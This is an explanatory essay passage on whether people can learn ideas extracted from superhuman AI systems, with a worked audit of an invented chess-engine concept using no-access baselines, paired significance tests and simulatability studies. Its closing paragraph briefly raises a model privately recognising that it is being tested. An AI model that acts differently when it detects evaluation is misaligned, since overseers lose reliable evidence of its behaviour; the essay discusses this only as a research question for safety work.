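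The Go results are also the closest thing here to evidence that people can extend what they learn from a superhuman system. Players improved in situations they couldn't have memorised, and they made new moves that differed from KataGo's. But moves easily counted as new in this study, because more than half of the games had become unique before move 10. Many of the new moves could have been small variations rather than new ideas.

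Some of the programs' ideas did become common knowledge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of the AlphaGo team on joseki, the standard patterns players learn for the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that taught itself the game, rediscovered the human patterns and then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Silver says that professionals studied the new patterns and that these are now normal at the top level.

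This happened without anyone having to extract a rule from a network. Players could study the programs' games and analyse their own moves with the programs. People should therefore learn more from an extraction method than from spending the same amount of time with the original system. In the AlphaZero experiment, the grandmasters also learned from the program's moves, and the extracted concepts only determined which positions they saw. The fairest control would be a group that chose its own positions to study with AlphaZero.

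### Science that people cannot follow

Chess and Go players get rapid feedback and play under fixed rules, but scientists have neither advantage. Scientists also disagree about what to do if models find answers that people can't follow. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt on this question from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*.

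Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who researches AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable parts.

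Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, treats this as a teaching problem. She draws on the "zone of proximal development", the education term for what learners can do with help but not alone. This is one reason for choosing world-class players, since AlphaZero's ideas may be only slightly beyond what they know. It also suggests that if a discovery requires ten new concepts, each built on the last, a few examples of the final one probably won't help.

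Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. One substitute would be to ask researchers to predict the results of new experiments before and after studying what a model has found. Better predictions afterward would show that they had learned something useful, even if they couldn't yet put it into words. They would still need to explain it to other scientists, who could then examine their reasoning.

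In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter worries more about whether people can use what AI discovers, which he separates from the problem of seeing inside a model. Even if researchers could trace every step of a network's calculation, the discovery might depend on concepts that people don't have. AI systems might also communicate in ways that suit one another, and produce more findings than laboratories and regulators can handle. Carter proposes systems that specialise in explaining discoveries and a "translation layer" between human and AI science.

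Carter's claim that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret seems too strong. Millions of people have taken his own example, the diabetes drug metformin, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors could use it because trials showed what it did to patients. Krenn wants physicists to know why an answer is true, but using a discovery takes much less understanding than that. Metformin did come from a long series of human experiments, though, and Carter is right that a discovery from an unfamiliar line of research could be much harder to fit into what people already know, or even to recognise as worth testing.

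STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is testing a way to make sure authors can still explain their own results. Authors may use AI, but every submission for 2027 must include a video of an author explaining the work. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

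A video is better evidence of understanding than a paper that a model could have written alone, but an author can rehearse an explanation that a model supplied. Answering an unexpected question without understanding the proof is harder. For instance, an author presenting the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem could be asked which step of the proof fails if the subspace no longer has to be closed.

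## Auditing a claimed extraction: a worked example

Suppose a team says it has extracted a new strategic concept, "borrowed time", from a chess engine. The team, the concept and all the figures in this example are invented. The team presents the concept as a rule that recommends a quiet pawn move in certain positions and otherwise recommends the move masters would play. The rule picks the engine's move in 97% of 10,000 positions.

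The masters' move differs from the engine's in 400 of those positions (another invented figure), so a player who always copied the masters would score 96%. In those 400 positions, the rule matches the engine's move only 120 times, or 30%.

### What to test first

An auditor should start with the cheapest tests, because a claim that fails one of them may not need the rest. For this claim, a sensible order is:

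1. **Read the rule and search for it.** Two people apply the rule separately to the same positions, and someone looks for the idea in chess books. The audit ends if the two people often choose different moves, since there is then no definite rule to test, or if the idea turns up under another name.
2. **Score the rule on new disputed positions**, drawn after the team has fixed its wording. The audit ends if the rule hardly ever finds the engine's move.
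3. **Compare it with a no-access baseline.** If someone who never saw the engine does as well, the claim to have extracted something new fails. The next test is then needed only to find out whether the engine uses the idea at all.
4. **Check the method and the supposed cause.** The audit ends if an untrained copy of the engine yields the same concept, or if altering the concept inside the trained engine doesn't affect its moves.
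5. **Play the positions out**, once from the rule's move and once from the masters'. The audit ends if the rule's moves win no more often.
6. **Teach the rule to students.** The claim to have taught people something new fails if they predict the engine no better than students who learned the baseline's rule.

The first two tests might take a day, and the last could take months. The order depends on the subject. In chess, a computer can play thousands of games overnight, but in biology the fifth test would be a laboratory experiment and probably come last.

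### The no-access baseline

For the baseline, a strong player who has never seen the engine writes a competing rule. The player gets everything else the team had, including the positions, the masters' moves and the same number of attempts. Neither the player nor the team should know which positions are disputed, because knowing that a position is disputed would be enough to rule out the masters' move.

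The player's rule finds the engine's move in 96 of the 400 disputed positions, or 24% (invented). Such a score wouldn't be surprising, since a strong player can often guess the best alternative to the usual move. So most of the extracted rule's 30% may have required no access to the engine.

If the team studied the engine's activations, it needs a second baseline, from someone who sees the engine's moves but not its activations. The first baseline tests only whether the engine contributed anything, while this one tests whether studying the activations helped.

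Several methods for examining the internals of language models have failed the second kind of comparison. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find what caused the behaviours. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Another model predicted the effects of such edits no better when it had activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than when it had only the conversation.

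The researchers also looked at four causes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported finding with natural language autoencoders. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked each model for five guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, the reported cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The reported causes may well be right, but models could often guess them without seeing the activations.

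A no-access baseline can also overturn an accepted result. Earlier researchers computed labels from a model's activations and took the model's ability to predict them as a sign of introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed that simple classifiers using only the input words predicted such labels about as well as the model did, or better. Li and colleagues showed one way this can happen. They trained a model to reconstruct the input text from another model's activations, and answering questions from the reconstruction worked about as well as a trained verbalizer on most tasks.

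Access to a model's internals does sometimes help. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to follow hidden decision rules. Given ten decisions from one of these models, another model worked out a rule and correctly predicted about 75% of the first model's other decisions. Measuring how sensitive the decision was to each input added 3 to 5 percentage points, but sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports that privileged access improved descriptions of a model's features. Since access helps in some cases and not in others, each new claim needs its own baseline.

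### Is a six-point lead enough?

The rule leads the baseline by 6 points in the invented example. If the two scores came from independent samples of 400 positions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{400} + \frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{400}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 points. The lead is therefore 1.9 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 12 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes a difference of one standard error as very weak evidence and one of five as beyond doubt, so this lead is nearer the weak end.

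The calculation also leaves out two sources of error. The baseline came from one player, and another might have scored 28%. The team may also have tried several rules and reported the best. If it had tested ten worthless rules, each against its own baseline on fresh positions, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would beat its baseline by at least six points.

A paired test makes better use of the data, because both rules faced the same 400 positions. Positions where both find the engine's move, or both miss it, can't show which rule is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the number where the extracted rule alone succeeds, $b$, and the number where the baseline alone succeeds, $c$. The version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

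$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here $b-c$ must be 24, but the two percentages don't determine $b+c$. These are two invented possibilities:

| | Both succeed | Only the extracted rule | Only the baseline | Neither | Standard error | $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large overlap | 80 | 40 | 16 | 264 | 1.8 points | 9.4 |
| Small overlap | 20 | 100 | 76 | 204 | 3.3 points | 3.0 |

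The same six points are fairly strong evidence of a difference if the overlap is large, but remain weak evidence if it is small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the improvement from pairing "free", since two models' scores on the same questions are usually positively correlated. An auditor should therefore ask the team for its results on each position as well as the totals.

The baseline found 80 of the extracted rule's 120 successes without the engine, so evidence of any new concept has to come mainly from the other 40, which are the ones to examine next. If those 40 positions share nothing that the rule describes, the rule's lead over the baseline may be real without supporting the team's explanation of it.

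If the overlap is small, the team needs more data. To halve the standard error, it would need 1,600 disputed positions, which means searching about 40,000 positions at this example's hypothetical rate.

### Testing the explanation on students

Even if the overlap is large and the rule passes the next two tests, the auditor still doesn't know whether the explanation would help anyone else understand the engine. Researchers test this by measuring simulatability, how well an observer can predict a model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where the observer predicts the answer to a given input, from counterfactual simulation, where the observer predicts what the model will do after someone changes the input.

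A student might have predicted the model well without any explanation, so the useful measure is how much the explanation adds. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, calculate

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. They tested 18 language models on decisions such as diagnosing heart disease, then changed up to two facts about each case and asked other models to predict the new answer. The models' explanations of their own decisions gave a gain of 11–37%.

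Most of that gain didn't depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the strongest models in each family, explanations from unrelated models were therefore about nine-tenths as useful. The small remaining advantage was statistically clear, although Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained each model to predict its own behaviour. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

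By the same formula, the invented lead, from 24% to 30%, is only about 8% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

Language models are cheap to use as students, but they tend to solve the problem themselves instead of using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balanced their tests so that a student who always gave the right answer would correctly predict the original model's answer 50% of the time. Language models that saw only the task and the names of the possible answers scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the original model's mistakes. For one group of questions about medical professions, an explanation that linked dentists to "teeth" worked no better than one that linked them to "professor".

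### Explanations that leak the answer

Another fault is that an explanation can give away the answer. In an example from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a model answers a question about what marathon runners risk by pushing themselves too hard. It chooses "exhaustion" and explains that someone who runs too hard is "likely to be exhausted". A student could predict the answer from this explanation without learning anything about how the model chose it.

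Leaks are hard to avoid, because good explanations often include their conclusions. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time on one set of questions and 97% on another. They therefore divided explanations into those that leaked and those that didn't, measured how much each group helped compared with seeing only the question, and averaged the two gains.

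This correction can fail when leaks are very common. If all but one of the explanations leak, that single case counts for half the score. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) points out this weakness and proposes a simpler remedy, which is to show students the explanations while they learn but not during the test.

The students were language models trained to imitate a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With 1,000 training reviews and no explanations, one student matched the program 91.5% of the time. Highlighting the words that the program's attention layers weighted most raised this to 93.9%. When the researchers deliberately let the position of the highlighted words reveal the program's classification, the student's score fell to 82.8%.

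Hiding the names of the answers doesn't solve the problem. Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", so that students would have to rely on the explanations. The best explanation was then one that merely revealed which name belonged to which label. They recommend using an explanation that leaks the names in this way as a control, using several different language models as students, and testing more cases where the original model is wrong.

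### Choosing the students

How much an explanation appears to help depends on who receives it. Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations improved a weaker language model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model had less to gain because it already predicted more answers correctly. A team could therefore make its concept look more informative by choosing weak students.

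Hong and Roth found that explanations helped human students too, but Pruthi and colleagues found no clear benefit. They gave 30 people film reviews with highlighted words, then asked them to predict the program's verdict on new reviews, half of which it had misjudged. People who had studied words chosen by two standard methods were right 68% and 69% of the time, compared with 75% for those who had studied random words. None of the differences were statistically significant, so the study was probably too small to show much either way.

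Another reason machine students can't replace people is that they don't show whether people can understand an explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations directly into programs that predict a model's behavior, and acknowledges that this can't distinguish informative explanations from ones people can understand.

For the invented claim, the auditor recruits 60 club players and randomly divides them into three groups of 20. One group studies the team's explanation, another studies the baseline player's, and the third gets neither. All three groups see the same example positions, then predict the engine's moves in 40 new positions, half of them disputed, without knowing which ones are disputed. The team fixed its explanation before anyone chose the new positions, so the explanation can't include the answers.

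In the disputed positions, players find the engine's move 15% of the time with no explanation, 22% with the baseline explanation, and 25% with the team's explanation (these figures are invented). The team's explanation adds 10 points over no explanation, but the baseline, written by someone who had never seen the engine, adds 7. The 3-point difference between them is about one standard error, even if we treat the 400 answers in each group as independent, which they aren't because each player gave 20.

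### Reaching a verdict

Different explanations for the team's result predict different patterns across the tests:

| Verdict | Disputed positions | Changing the concept inside the engine | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and new | The rule clearly beats the no-access baseline | The engine's moves change as predicted | Nobody finds an earlier source, and students learn more than from the baseline explanation |
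| Faithful but known | The rule predicts the engine, but so does the baseline or a published idea | The engine's moves change as predicted | Experts recognise the concept |
| True but not from the model | The rule doesn't beat the baseline | The engine's moves don't change as predicted | The rule's moves win more games than the masters' |
| Confabulated | The rule doesn't beat the baseline | The engine's moves don't change as predicted | The rule's moves win no more games, however convincing the explanation sounds |
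| Undecided | The lead is within the margin of error, or depends on one baseline | The test is missing or gives mixed results | Students gain too little to tell the explanations apart |

A concept that ties with the baseline may be a familiar idea that the engine uses or a good idea that the team supplied, and only the test inside the engine can distinguish the two. A concept can also be faithful and new but wrong, if it describes a mistake that the engine makes and the masters don't, so the team still has to play the positions out after the first verdict.

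The audit of "borrowed time" is inconclusive. The paired test suggests that the rule captures something about the engine beyond what the baseline captures, but the student test hasn't shown that people can learn it. The team could reasonably publish the rule as a candidate concept, along with the 40 positions that support it, but it would be premature to call it a discovery.

### When nobody can judge the answers

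Suppose the engine is so strong that neither people nor other programs can tell whether its moves are good, even by playing games. The auditor can no longer use the fifth test. The other tests can still expose a confabulation, because they compare the rule with what the engine does rather than with the right answer. But "faithful and new" would then mean only that the engine plays in an unfamiliar way, which could be brilliant or flawed.

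Some claims are even harder to check, because the model's behaviour doesn't show whether they are true either. For example, a safety team might want to know whether a model privately recognised that it was in a test. Karvonen and colleagues argue for trying the method on similar questions whose answers researchers can measure, as they did by editing prompts. As with planted knowledge, failure on these easier questions would be strong evidence against a method, but success would support it only to the extent that they resemble the harder ones.
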